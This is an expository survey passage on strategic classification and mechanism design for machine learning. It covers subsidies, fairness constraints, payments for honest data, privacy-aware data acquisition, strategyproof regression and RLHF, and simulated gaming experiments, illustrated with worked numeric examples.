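One remedy is to subsidize the high-cost group. Suppose the college starts with a threshold of 0.6 and then offers to cover half of that group's costs. Everyone now pays 5 per unit, so the college can raise its threshold to 0.7 and judge everyone correctly.

A high-cost applicant with a true score of 0.55 used to spend 0.5 and now spends 0.75, even with the subsidy. One with a true score of 0.65 used to spend nothing and now spends 0.25. In the low-cost group, qualified applicants also spend more, and unqualified applicants who used to get in no longer do. No applicant gains. The subsidy would have helped the high-cost group if the threshold had already been 0.7, so the harm comes from the college's freedom to raise its standard.

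Hu and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the decision maker must weigh the cost of the subsidy against its own classification errors. In their example, the best threshold without a subsidy is about 0.40, which rejects no qualified member of the high-cost group. With a subsidy, the decision maker does best by covering 44% of that group's costs and raising the threshold to about 0.55. A high-cost applicant with a true score of 0.35 then pays 0.99 instead of 0.47, and the decision maker rejects about 7% of the group's qualified members.

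The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that subsidies usually do harm. Hu and colleagues found further examples with linear costs, including one where wrongly rejecting someone counted twice as much as wrongly admitting them. They suggest that a decision maker can avoid the problem by continuing to classify people as it did before the subsidy, but this may lead to more errors. If the college kept its threshold at 0.6, it would also admit unqualified members of the high-cost group, and its error would double to 10%.

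### Unequal knowledge of the rule

Groups can also differ in what they know. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021), the decision maker hides a linear scoring rule, and people infer it from their peers' features and scores. A group learns nothing about how the rule weights features that don't vary among its members, so it puts no effort into them. The changes people make in this model affect their true quality, and the decision maker wants to maximize total improvement.

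In one example, quality depends on three features with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group knows about the first and third features, and the other about the second and third. The best rule weights all three equally, because both groups respond to the third feature even though it matters least.

The rule that produces the most total improvement can also lower one group's quality. In another example, only the second of two features affects quality. One group knows only how the rule treats the first feature, and its members' two features rise and fall together. The other group improves most when the rule penalises the first feature, so the rule that maximises total improvement does this. Members of the first group respond to the penalty by lowering both features, which reduces their quality.

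Bechavod and colleagues proved that if one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, neither group becomes worse. Different information alone therefore never makes a group worse, but it can make one group improve more than the other. With equal costs, the gap in improvement is at most the distance between the parts of the true rule that the two groups can learn. The actual gap can be much smaller. In their simulations with Taiwanese credit data, the limit was about 0.5 for groups divided by age and for groups divided by education, but the gap was 0.34 for age and 0.05 for education.

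In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025) model both groups as receiving equally noisy information about the rule. If people take this information at face value, more noise eventually hurts the low-cost group more, because its members put more effort into changes that aren't worth it. At some level of noise, both groups gain equally. But if one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, the paper's formula implies that both gain nothing at that level, so the equality is little reason to hide the rule. When people instead combine the information with prior beliefs, the gap between the groups stays bounded and is often smallest at an intermediate level of transparency.

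People may also copy an accepted applicant instead of trying to work out the rule. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) argues that individual fairness encourages this, because if similar people must get similar decisions, an applicant can succeed by becoming similar to an accepted peer. The applicant's options then depend on which accepted people are nearby and visible, so two equally qualified applicants who would find it equally hard to change may have different chances. The paper's training method simulates this copying and randomly varies which peers each person can see. In experiments, the method made decisions for similar people more consistent, but the simulation assumed that people copy their peers.

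### Fairness constraints and their limits

Audits can replace some of a rule's strictness, though they harm honest people they wrongly flag. Another approach builds fairness into the choice of rule. Diana and colleagues look for the rule that minimises the highest error rate of any group after people respond to it, a criterion called minimax group fairness.

Under this criterion, the two-group college would set its threshold at 0.65, which gives both groups the same error rate. But if the college began at 0.6, it would have to start rejecting qualified members of the high-cost group. Equal error rates therefore don't ensure that the groups share the harm equally.

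Diana and colleagues mention an alternative by Keswani and Celis, which maximises accuracy while limiting the gap in social burden. With a limit of 0.05, the two-group college would have to choose 0.6, which would not reduce its accuracy.

The minimax method is efficient for separable costs if there are only a few groups and their costs satisfy the condition described earlier. For other costs, Diana and colleagues reduce the problem to a series of ordinary strategic learning problems with different weights on the groups. This produces a collection of rules, and the decision maker draws one at random and shows it to people before they respond. For four groups and a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm solves about 4,400 such problems, each of which may itself be intractable. The guarantee also requires enough data on the smallest group, which had only 50 people in one of their credit data sets.

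The experiments used a simple shift of a linear rule instead of solving each problem exactly. When all simulated groups could move equally far, the method did about as well as ignoring gaming during training and then shifting the rule by the average distance people could move. Its advantage grew as the groups differed more in how far they could move.

A fairness constraint can also backfire if people know about it. Lowering a threshold may bring two groups' acceptance rates closer together on honest data, but gaming can leave a larger gap than before if the new threshold is just within reach of many people in the group that can game more easily and few in the other. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compares public constraints, which risk this reversal, with private ones, under which fewer qualified people get in because they misjudge what the rule requires.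 It proposes publishing a list of possible constraints without revealing which one applies. People then learn from the results of repeated attempts.

In simulations on four data sets, this produced smaller gaps in acceptance rates than public constraints did, and about as many or more qualified people were accepted. But the paper also proves that people eventually discover the true constraint, and then know as much as if it had been public. Its figures suggest that the benefit fades as people learn. In one test, the gap rose from 0.170 after five rounds to 0.188 after 40 at the slowest learning rate, and reached 0.196 at the fastest. The proposal also does little for people who apply for a mortgage or a college place only once.

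### When leniency harms qualified people too

How much a decision maker loses by being lenient depends on who is applying and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The one-group college loses accuracy at any threshold below 0.7, while the two-group college can lower its threshold to 0.6 without loss. But a lender facing the same two groups would still choose 0.7 if it lost more on a bad loan than it gained on a good one. All its mistakes would then be rejections of qualified people in the high-cost group. In a simulation in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, however, a decision maker that adjusted its own preferences reduced both unfairness and manipulation with only a slight loss of utility.

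Leniency can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Milli and colleagues give the example of an aid organisation after a natural disaster. People in need may find it very hard to change the features the organisation looks at, so a strict rule would exclude them. But if the rule is easy to game, scarce aid goes to people who don't need it.

The original college faces the same problem if half its applicants are qualified and it has only enough places for that half. Suppose it draws lots among everyone who reaches the threshold, and applicants must decide before the draw whether to raise their scores.

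| Threshold | Chance of a place after reaching it | Average spending by qualified applicants | Their average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77% | 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 87% | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Qualified applicants do worst under the most lenient threshold, because they lose places to people who entered the draw by gaming their scores. They do better at a threshold of 0.6 than at 0.7 because they spend much less on raising their scores, although some still miss out at 0.6.

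## When the suppliers of training data act strategically

So far, the college has learned from honest records. But people who supply training data may want to save effort, protect their privacy, earn as much as they can, or steer the model towards results they prefer. The remedies are to pay suppliers in ways that make it worthwhile to provide careful, honest data, and to fit the model so that no one gains from a false report.

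### Paying for effort

A worker who labels examples carelessly produces noisy labels, but the buyer sees only the labels and not the effort. The buyer can't check them against the truth either, because the truth is what it is paying to find out. Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2018), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, get around this by comparing each worker with the others. Worker i reports a value y_i for a point x_i and receives

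c_i − d_i·(y_i − f̂₋ᵢ(x_i))²,

where f̂₋ᵢ is the model that the buyer fits to everybody else's reports, and c_i and d_i are constants.

In their model, a worker who puts in effort e reports the true value plus a random error with mean zero and variance σ_i(e)². More effort lowers the variance, with diminishing returns. Because workers' errors are independent, the expected squared gap is the worker's own variance plus the variance of the prediction from the others. The worker can influence only their own variance, so they choose the effort that minimises d_i·σ_i(e)² + e. The buyer can make this any effort level it wants by setting

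d_i = −1 / (2·σ_i(e)·σ_i′(e)),

where σ_i′(e) is the (negative) rate at which σ_i changes with effort.

Suppose ten workers estimate the same quantity, an estimate made with effort e has variance 1/e, and the buyer wants an effort of 2 from each worker. The formula gives d = 4, and setting c to 4.22 makes the expected payment equal to the effort.

| Effort | Worker's variance | Expected payment | Payment minus effort |
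|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.67 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3 | −1 |

If the other workers are careless, the payment falls by the same amount in every row, so an effort of 2 is best whatever they do. Cai and colleagues proved that the sum of the buyer's errors and payments is then as low as if the buyer could order each worker to put in a certain effort and pay only for that effort.

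The buyer has to know how each worker's accuracy depends on effort. If a worker's variance is actually 0.5/e, they put in an effort of only 1.41 and make a profit of 1.17. If it is 2/e, the worker loses money at any effort and refuses the job. The payment can also be negative. If errors are normally distributed, a worker who puts in the right effort would owe the buyer money about one time in six, and few labelling platforms could enforce that debt.

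The workers in this model choose only their effort, not what they report. Real workers could agree to report the same number without looking at the task, and each would still collect the full 4.22. The rule also needs at least one more worker than the minimum needed to fit the model, because otherwise the buyer has no prediction to compare a report with. Choosing which points to ask about is NP-hard in general, but an approximate solution gives an equally good approximation of the lowest total cost.

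### Sources that share the benefit but not the cost

Patients in a medical study and users who rate restaurants often receive no payment for their data, but they benefit if the resulting model is accurate. *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates with Strategic Data Sources* (Roussillon, Gast and colleagues, 2022) analyses this as a game in which each source chooses the precision of its data (the inverse of its variance). Each source alone bears the burden of providing more precise data, while everyone shares the benefit.

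In textbook theory, the variance of a regression estimate falls in proportion to 1/n as the number of sources n grows. It falls more slowly when sources act strategically, because each source relies on the others and supplies less precise data as n grows. In the simplest case, all sources measure the same quantity, a source loses λ^p by supplying data of precision λ, and everyone's loss from error equals the variance of the combined estimate.

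| Cost of precision λ | Fall in variance with 100 times as many sources |
|---|---|
| Precision is fixed | by a factor of 100 |
| λ³ | by a factor of 10 |
| λ² | by a factor of 4.6 |
| λ | none |

If supplying precision λ costs a source λ, adding precision is worthwhile only until the total across all sources reaches 1, so a thousand sources produce an estimate only as precise as one source would. If the cost is λ² instead, a study planner who doubles the number of participants to halve the variance would reduce it by only 21%.

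Roussillon and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the variance when sources have different costs, and it still falls more slowly than 1/n. Their main analysis assumes that sources truthfully report how precise their data are, so the analyst can give imprecise data less weight. Ordinary least squares doesn't need this information and has similar bounds, but under it a single source with very high costs can ruin the estimate.

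### Rewarding honest data without a test set

A company that sells a whole dataset can copy, change or invent records. The buyer could pay according to how well a model trained on the data does on a test set, but the buyer may not have a test set, and a biased one would reward sellers for biasing their data in the same way. *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (Chen, Shen and Zheng, 2020) proposes paying each seller according to how much their data reveal about the other sellers' data. This is a form of peer prediction, which rewards people by comparing their reports when nobody can check the truth.

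Let θ be the unknown quantity that the buyer wants to learn, p(θ) its probability before any data arrive, and p(θ|D) its probability given dataset D. The score for datasets D₁ and D₂ is the logarithm of

Σ p(θ|D₁)·p(θ|D₂) / p(θ),

where the sum runs over all possible values of θ. If the datasets are related only through θ, this sum equals p(D₂|D₁)/p(D₂), which is how much likelier D₂ becomes once one knows D₁. A seller who submits D₁ is therefore making a prediction about D₂, and a logarithmic score is highest on average for a prediction that matches the seller's real information. The average score of honest sellers is the mutual information between their datasets, and no way of processing one dataset can increase the information it contains about another.

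For example, two hospitals have data on whether a drug works. Before anyone sees the data, the drug is equally likely to work or not. Each hospital's data indicate the right answer 80% of the time. One hospital reports honestly, and the other has data that favour the drug.

| Probability implied by the second hospital's report | Score if the first hospital's data favour the drug | Score if they don't | Average score |
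|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 0.31 | −0.45 | 0.07 |
| 95% (exaggerated) | 0.43 | −0.78 | 0.05 |
| 50% (uninformative) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% (reversed) | −0.45 | 0.31 | −0.21 |

The guarantee is only that altering data never raises a seller's expected reward. A change that leaves p(θ|D) the same doesn't lower the expected reward. Any change that alters p(θ|D) lowers it if θ has finitely many possible values, each value produces a different distribution of data, and the other sellers have enough data.

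To keep payments positive and within a budget, Chen and colleagues rescale the scores so that the lowest possible score earns nothing, but this weakens the incentive to submit honest data. If the hospitals can only submit reports of 80%, 50% or 20%, a hospital earns on average 68% of the maximum payment for honest data and 59% for uninformative data. Somebody with no data could also collect that 59%, and could do so repeatedly by opening more accounts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and assume that the buyer can verify each seller's identity.

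Honesty is the best choice only if the others are honest too. If both hospitals always reported that the drug works, each would score 0.31 every time, more than four times the honest average. A version for data that arrive daily makes such coordination harder. It compares how well a seller's data match the others' data from the same day and from the next day, when θ has a new value. A false report that everyone repeats each day matches both equally well, so it earns no more than uninformative data.

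### Buying data from people who are reluctant to sell

Sometimes the buyer can verify the data, but people want different prices for them. Chen, Immorlica and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation*, consider a health agency that wants to know a population's average weight. It can bring a scale, so nobody can lie, but people who are very heavy or very light may want more money to step on it. Chen and Zheng (2018) point out in *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation* that a fixed price biases the sample towards people who don't mind sharing their data, unless the price is high enough for everyone.

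In the worked example from Chen, Immorlica and colleagues, being weighed costs half the population 0, a quarter 4 and a quarter 8, and the agency can spend 7 per person. Suppose these groups weigh 70, 80 and 100 kg on average, so the true mean is 80 kg. A fixed price of 7 attracts only people with costs of 0 and 4, whose mean is 73.3 kg. The agency does better by letting people choose between being weighed for 7.20 and taking an 80% chance of being weighed and paid 8. People with a cost of 8 choose the 80% option, and the others have no reason to prefer it. The agency multiplies each weight from the 80% option by 1.25 to make up for the people it didn't weigh. Its estimate is then correct on average, and it spends 7 per person.

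The multiplication removes the bias but adds noise, so the best menu balances the two. With a small budget, the agency should buy each person's data with a probability inversely proportional to the square root of their cost. With a medium budget, it should treat everyone below a certain cost alike. Both rules require the agency to know how costs are distributed. Chen and Zheng drop this requirement by learning the distribution from people who arrive in random order, with a variance at most a constant factor higher than the best possible.

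Choosing the 80% option itself reveals something about a person's weight. Chen and Zheng assume that people don't mind this, which is doubtful for people who ask a high price because their weight embarrasses them.

### People who value their privacy

*Truthful Linear Regression* (Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett, 2018) studies people who can lie about a sensitive answer and who are harmed when the published model reveals information about them. It measures this harm using differential privacy. A computation is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

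Under full differential privacy, a person's payment would hardly depend on their answer, so it would give them little reason to be honest. Cummings and colleagues therefore let each person's own payment depend on their answer, but limit how much others can learn about that answer from the model and their own payments. The analyst splits people at random into two groups, fits a regression to each group's data and adds noise to the results. Each person is then paid according to how well their answer agrees with the other group's model.

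Protecting privacy also introduces a small error into the payment rule. The analyst has to use ridge regression, which pulls the coefficients towards zero, because otherwise one person's data could have an unlimited effect on the model. This biases the model's predictions, so the payment rule rewards people for misreporting slightly in the same direction. The bias shrinks as the number of people n grows, so nearly everyone has almost nothing to gain by lying.

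Without privacy concerns, the squared error of an estimate from n people falls in proportion to 1/n. With privacy concerns, one setting that the theorem allows guarantees a squared error of order n^(−1/4), so halving this bound takes 16 times as many people instead of twice as many. The total payment also falls towards zero as n grows, because each person's privacy loss becomes tiny. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that this would not happen if people also wanted a fixed sum for taking part.

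A platform can also compensate people with a better service. In *Optimal Data Acquisition with Privacy-Aware Agents* (Cummings, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022), people join if the accuracy of the platform's estimate is worth the loss of privacy to them. The platform chooses how much noise to add and how much weight to give each person. A lower weight protects a person's privacy better because their data affect the result less.

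Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split. Half will join only if their ε is at most 0.1, and the other half only if it is at most 0.02.

| Who joins and how the platform weights them | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Everyone, with equal weights | 7.2 percentage points |
| Only the less concerned half | 3.6 percentage points |
| Everyone, with weights proportional to the ε they accept | 3.0 percentage points |

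The platform gives reluctant people less weight, whereas the health agency gave them more. The platform can do this because the model assumes that people's privacy concerns are unrelated to their data. If people with one opinion cared more about privacy, the weighting would bias the result.

### Steering the model

Some suppliers care about the model itself. For example, three sources might have true values of 2, 4 and 9, and each wants a shared estimate, the mean of their reports, to be as close as possible to its own value. If all three report truthfully, the mean is 5. The source with 9 can report 21 instead, which raises the mean to 9. The source with 2 can then report −19, which lowers the mean to 2. If there is no limit on reports, these two sources will keep changing theirs indefinitely.

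With the median, the estimate is 4. If the source with 9 reports 21 or 21,000, the median stays at 4, and if it reports a number below 4, the median moves further from 9. The source with 2 likewise can't bring the median closer to 2, and the source with 4 already has the estimate it wants. No source gains by lying, whatever the others report. A method with this property is called strategyproof.

A report shifts the mean, which minimises the sum of squared errors, in proportion to its distance from it, but affects the median, which minimises the sum of absolute errors, only through the side on which it lies. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) extended this from a single number to regression. If each agent cares about the prediction at one point, minimising the sum of absolute errors is group strategyproof, meaning that no coalition can misreport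 so that some members gain and none lose. The result requires a convex class of models and a fixed rule for breaking ties. Minimising squared error or many other measures of error doesn't have this property.

One of their examples is the fashion chain Zara, which forecast each store's demand partly from its manager's requests. Managers often asked for more than they needed, especially when they suspected the warehouse would run short of a popular item. The theorem fits this case only partly, because it assumes a manager wants an accurate forecast for the store. A manager who expects only part of the order may want a forecast that is too high.

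A person who rates search results cares about many data points. Dekel and colleagues give the example of an animal lover who marks down the carmaker's website for the query "Jaguar" so that pages about the cat rank higher. They found a nearly strategyproof method without payments only for restricted classes of models, and its total loss can be up to three times the minimum. If payments are allowed, they can handle any measure of loss by charging each agent for the harm its report does to the others.

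Such charges would make the mean safe to use in the example with three sources. If the source with 9 is honest, the mean is 5 and its own squared error is 16. Its report raises the squared error of the other two from 2 to 10, so it pays 8, for a total loss of 24. If it reports 21 instead, its own error disappears, but the others' squared error rises to 74, so it pays 72.

### The accuracy lost to strategyproofness

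For the values 2, 4 and 9, the sum of squared errors is 26 with the mean and 29 with the median, which is 12% higher. The difference can be much larger. If 51 sources have a value of 0 and 49 have a value of 1, the median is 0 and its sum of squared errors is 1.96 times that of the mean.

In *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) showed that absolute-error regression stays group strategyproof if the analyst gives people different weights or adds a convex penalty on complicated models, provided that neither the weights nor the penalty depends on the reports. They also proved that no strategyproof method can guarantee a squared error below twice that of least squares. The best known guarantee was n times the least-squares error, where n is the number of people.

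Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, found the exact answer. For a model with d coefficients, including the intercept, the best possible guarantee is d + 1 times the least-squares error. Their method minimises

Σ √τ_i·|y_i − prediction_i|,

where τ_i is person i's leverage, the amount by which the least-squares prediction for that person changes when their own report rises by 1. Leverage depends only on public features, so nobody can affect their weight by lying. The proof has four steps:

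1. Split the errors of any linear model into a part that changing the coefficients can't affect and a part that it can. The unaffected part is the same for every model, so it contributes at most the least-squares error.
2. The size of the other part is at most the weighted sum above.
3. The method makes this sum as small as possible, so it is no larger than the sum for the least-squares model.
4. Leverages add up to d, so the sum for the least-squares model is at most √d times the square root of the least-squares error. Squaring this gives d times the least-squares error, and adding the unaffected part gives d + 1.

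Randomisation can improve the guarantee. To estimate a single number, the analyst uses the mean with probability ½ and otherwise picks one report at random. If the source whose true value is 9 exaggerates by 3, the mean moves 1 closer to 9. But there is a 1 in 6 chance that the analyst picks that source's report, which is now 3 away from 9. The expected gain and loss are both 0.5, so the source has no reason to exaggerate. Huang and colleagues generalise this by fitting a random set of about d/2 reports exactly and using least squares for the rest.

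| Coefficients | Best guarantee without a lottery | Best guarantee with a lottery, if people minimise expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.83 |
| 50 | 51 | 1.96 |

The lottery works only if the sources consider an error of 2 exactly twice as bad as an error of 1. If they care about squared error instead, the source with 9 gains by exaggerating. Huang and colleagues proved that no lottery can guarantee less than d + 1 in that case.

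These worst cases can be a poor guide to a particular dataset. With the values 2, 4 and 9, the lottery's expected squared error is 39, higher than the median's 29. The guarantee of d + 1 is also weak when the outcome is hard to predict. If least squares explains half the variation, predicting the average for everyone gives only twice the error of least squares, far below the 11 times that the guarantee allows for ten coefficients.

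### Raters who train language models

Developers train language models partly on human feedback. Raters compare answers, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices and trains the language model to score well on it. A rater with strong views can exaggerate them, much like the source with a value of 9. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes each rater's preferences by weights on features of the answers. It analyses what happens when the developer takes the median of each weight across raters.

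Suppose five raters give humour weights of −3, −2, −1, 1 and 2. The mean is −0.6, but the rater with a weight of 2 can make it positive by acting as if their weight were 6. The median is −1, and neither rater who likes humour can change it by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a rater can never flip the sign of a median weight in the direction they want.

If the language model can adjust each feature independently, only the sign of each weight matters. The model uses as much humour as possible if the weight on humour is positive and as little as possible if it is negative. The paper makes a similar assumption, but real answers involve trade-offs between features. Suppose three raters weight accuracy and humour at 1 and 0, 1 and 2, and 3 and 1, and the ratio of the median weights determines the balance between the two features. Both medians are 1. The third rater, who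 wants a ratio of 3 to 1, can get it by reporting a weight of ⅓ on humour instead of 1, which lowers the median for humour to ⅓. Taking the median for each feature separately therefore prevents some manipulation but not all of it.

### Groups that coordinate their data

Group strategyproofness protects against some coalitions, but not those that use side payments. With true values of 2, 4 and 9, the sources with 4 and 9 can raise the median only if the source with 4 reports a higher value, which makes its own result worse. If each source's loss is its squared error, moving the median to 6.5 reduces the loss of the source with 9 by 18.75 and increases the loss of the source with 4 by only 6.25, so the source with 9 can pay the other to lie.

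Groups can also coordinate for a common goal, as the ride-share drivers did when they logged off together to raise fares. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action when the group acts through the data a learning system uses. Strategyproof regression treats features as public facts, so it doesn't cover groups whose members can change their features as well as their labels.

Suppose a recruitment firm trains a model on 100,000 CVs whose owners report whether they did well in their jobs. An unusual formatting mark appears in 100 of the CVs, and 20 of the owners of those 100 did well. The members of a group then add the mark to their CVs and all report that they did well.

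| Members of the group | Share of marked CVs with a good outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 93% |

A model that learns the pattern will favour anyone who later uses the mark. One person has almost no effect, but 100 people, or 0.1% of the data, are enough to make most marked CVs look successful. Using a median would not help the firm, because the group only has to outnumber the few other people who use the mark. The firm could ignore rare marks, but it would also lose rare features that really predict success.

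## Simulated gaming on real and synthetic data

Most experiments in strategic classification combine real data with simulated behaviour. Researchers start with a data set of, say, loan applicants, treat the recorded features as honest and hold the labels fixed. They choose a cost function and train a classifier on part of the data. They then compute the best response to that classifier for each person in the rest of the data, replace the recorded features with the result, and count how often the classifier is still right.

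A simulation can show how well a method works when its model of behaviour is right, or how quickly its accuracy falls when researchers deliberately give it the wrong costs. It can't show whether real people would behave as the model assumes.

### Spam reviews on Apontador

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site where users recommend places. Half the reviews were spam. The researchers used 15 of the 60 available features and rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1. They set the costs by hand to represent the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a review.

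| Change of one standard deviation | Cost | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 1 | links, email addresses, phone numbers, other contact details, digits, the place's rating, its number of reviews |
| Increase | 1 | followers, ratio of followers to accounts followed, two automated scores |
| Increase | 0.1 | words, distinct words, capital letters, reviews posted by the user |

A spammer loses sales by removing a link but loses almost nothing by making a review longer. Hardt and colleagues called the exact values "rather arbitrary".

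A test with these same costs would have favoured their algorithm, so they trained it on wrong ones. The simulated spammers faced a cost of

(1 − ε)·max(0, α·(y − x)) + ε·|y − x|²,

where α lists the costs in the table. The algorithm ignored the squared term and used a randomly distorted version of α. Hardt and colleagues compared it with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that takes no account of gaming.

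Without the squared term, a spammer could add one standard deviation of links and gain one standard deviation of followers at no cost, because the two changes cancel out in the first term. Making both changes does not raise the score under a rule based on accurate costs, but it may under a rule based on distorted costs. With ε = 0.1 and one of the distortions that Hardt and colleagues used, a spammer could raise the score by about 1.36, while the algorithm assumed a maximum of 1. The algorithm still outperformed the SVM, even with only a small amount of gaming.

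The experiments also included a hybrid that replaced the assumed costs α′ with (1 − γ)α′ + γβ, where β lists the SVM's weights. At γ = 1, the hybrid is the SVM with its threshold moved to allow for gaming. Mixtures were often more accurate than the original algorithm's purely cost-based weights. Those weights are the best possible when the costs are separable and correct, so the hybrid's advantage comes from errors in the assumed costs.

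### Training through simulated responses

In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld returned to the Apontador data with a more flexible method, strategic empirical risk minimisation. Ordinary training looks for the rule with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Their method looks for the rule with the lowest loss after everyone in the examples has responded to it:

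min over f of Σ L(f(Δ_f(x_i)), y_i),

where Δ_f(x_i) is person i's best response to the rule f, and L is the loss.

Standard training software improves a rule in small steps by following the slope of the loss. Best responses don't have a useful slope, because a tiny change in a threshold can switch someone from not moving to moving a long way. Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore replaced the all-or-nothing benefit of acceptance with a smooth S-shaped curve, which makes the response change gradually. They used a steeper version of the same curve to simulate responses in the test.

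A classifier that ignored gaming was 81% accurate when nobody gamed it and about 54% accurate when people did. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm reached about 69% when the squared term in the cost was close to zero, but its accuracy quickly fell to 50%, no better than chance, as that term grew. The new method reached about 80% once the squared term made up at least a fifth of the cost.

The original algorithm did much worse here than in its creators' own tests on the same data. But the comparison was uneven, because the new method trained with the exact cost function used in the test, while the original algorithm can only handle separable costs. The difference therefore reflects both knowledge of the costs and the quality of the method. On credit data, Levanon and Rosenfeld also found that mildly penalizing social burden reduced it considerably with little or no loss of accuracy.

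Podimata notes that the method has no theoretical guarantees and objects to the smoothing because, in the situations that motivate the field, a decision maker who accounts for best responses often can't find a smooth loss. The method also requires the score to be linear in whatever people can change. One can use it with a neural network by assuming that people change the network's internal representation of their features, but an applicant can directly change only the features themselves, such as income.

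Simulated responses can also interfere with the loss used in training. The hinge loss, which SVMs use, favors rules that leave a margin between people and the decision boundary. People who game a rule move only as far as the boundary, so they end up with almost no margin wherever they started. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* therefore proposes a "strategic hinge loss" that redefines the margin to account for people's responses.

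### When simulated agents are bad at gaming

Some simulations smooth the problem more crudely, by assuming that people want the highest possible score instead of just acceptance. Suppose the college accepts anyone with a score of at least 0.5, acceptance is worth 2, and raising a score from x to z costs (z − x)²/0.02. Nobody should raise their score by more than 0.2. If the simulation replaces the value of acceptance with 10(z − 0.5), everyone raises their score by 0.1. An applicant at 0.35 stops at 0.45, still below the threshold, while one at 0.48 goes to 0.58, which is higher than necessary. With 30(z − 0.5), the college's threshold is the same, but everyone raises their score by 0.3, at a cost of 4.5, which is more than acceptance is worth.

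Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, instead look for the least costly change that gets a person accepted, and keep it only if it costs less than acceptance is worth. For linear rules, this reproduces the exact best response. They compared the two approaches on nine real data sets, discarding any simulated move that failed or cost too much. In one set of loan data, they found ways to game a linear rule for 4% of people with the crude method and for 25% with their own. The higher figure is closer to the truth, because every move that survives the check would get someone accepted at an acceptable cost. A rule can therefore look robust merely because the simulated agents are bad at gaming it.

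Training on poorly simulated responses can also make a model less accurate. Geary and colleagues trained neural networks on each of the nine data sets and tested them against gaming. On six, networks trained with the crude responses were less accurate than networks trained without any allowance for gaming, though some differences were small. Their full method, which also accounts for how responses change as the rule changes, was more accurate than ordinary training on seven data sets, by about one to five percentage points. It tied on one and did slightly worse on the other.

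### When the assumed behaviour is wrong

Levanon and Rosenfeld ran two tests on synthetic data in which their method started from wrong assumptions. In the first, the assumed cost of changing features was four times the true cost. The method's accuracy was 74%, compared with nearly 100% when it was given the true cost. Training against the worst case in a range of plausible costs raised accuracy to 91%.

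In the second test, people's two features were linked, so they could only move along a curve. A method that assumed they could change either feature freely was 52% accurate, while a classifier that ignored gaming was 89% accurate, so preparing for the wrong kind of gaming can be worse than not preparing at all. When the method estimated the curve from the data, its accuracy rose to 98%.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* distinguishes two ways a rule trained on perfectly rational agents can fail. Over-defence occurs when people game less than those agents. If half the applicants to the original college never change their scores, a threshold of 0.7 wrongly rejects 10% of all applicants. Under-defence occurs when people game more than those agents. If applicants are willing to raise their scores by 0.3, the same threshold wrongly admits 10% of them.

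The paper attributes under-defence to people who overshoot the point where a rational agent would stop. With a single threshold, overshooting alone does no harm, because those people would have been accepted anyway. The mistakes come from people who put in more effort than acceptance is worth.

### Retraining on an invented population

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, invented the population as well as its behaviour. In their Monte Carlo simulation, which draws people at random from a specified distribution, a policymaker predicts an outcome from three features. The first feature predicts the outcome best but is also the easiest to change. People want a high prediction, and their costs rise with the square of the change they make. The paper's 2023 draft gives these squared losses:

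| Rule | Weight on first feature | Loss on training data | Loss once people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.04 | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 0.06 | 3.28 | 626 |
| Retrained twice | 3.11 | 0.27 | 4,332 |
| Retrained three times | 0.12 | 3.07 | 619 |
| Anticipates gaming | 0.50 | 9.16 | 1.94 |
| Anticipates gaming, knows only how costs are distributed | 0.31 | 7.00 | 3.38 |
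| Anticipates gaming, wrong costs | 0.66 | 6.89 | 10.83 |

Predicting the average outcome for everyone, using no features, would give a loss of about 10. Ordinary regression does about 400 times worse than this, and the rule with wrong costs does slightly worse.

With repeated retraining, the weight on the first feature swings between large and small. When the weight is large, people inflate the feature so much that it stops being useful, and the next regression gives it almost no weight. People then stop inflating it, so it becomes useful again. After a thousand rounds, the loss was still alternating between about 11,600 and 565. Pooling the data from all earlier rounds reduced the swings, but the result was still worse than anticipating gaming from the start.

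Björkegren and colleagues chose the parameters to illustrate the problem, so the loss of 3,961 does not indicate how much harm gaming does in practice. Most of the loss results from making gaming ten times easier for people whose first feature is above 0.2, about 42% of the population. Under ordinary regression, these people raise their predicted outcomes by about 93, while actual outcomes in the population have a standard deviation of about 3.

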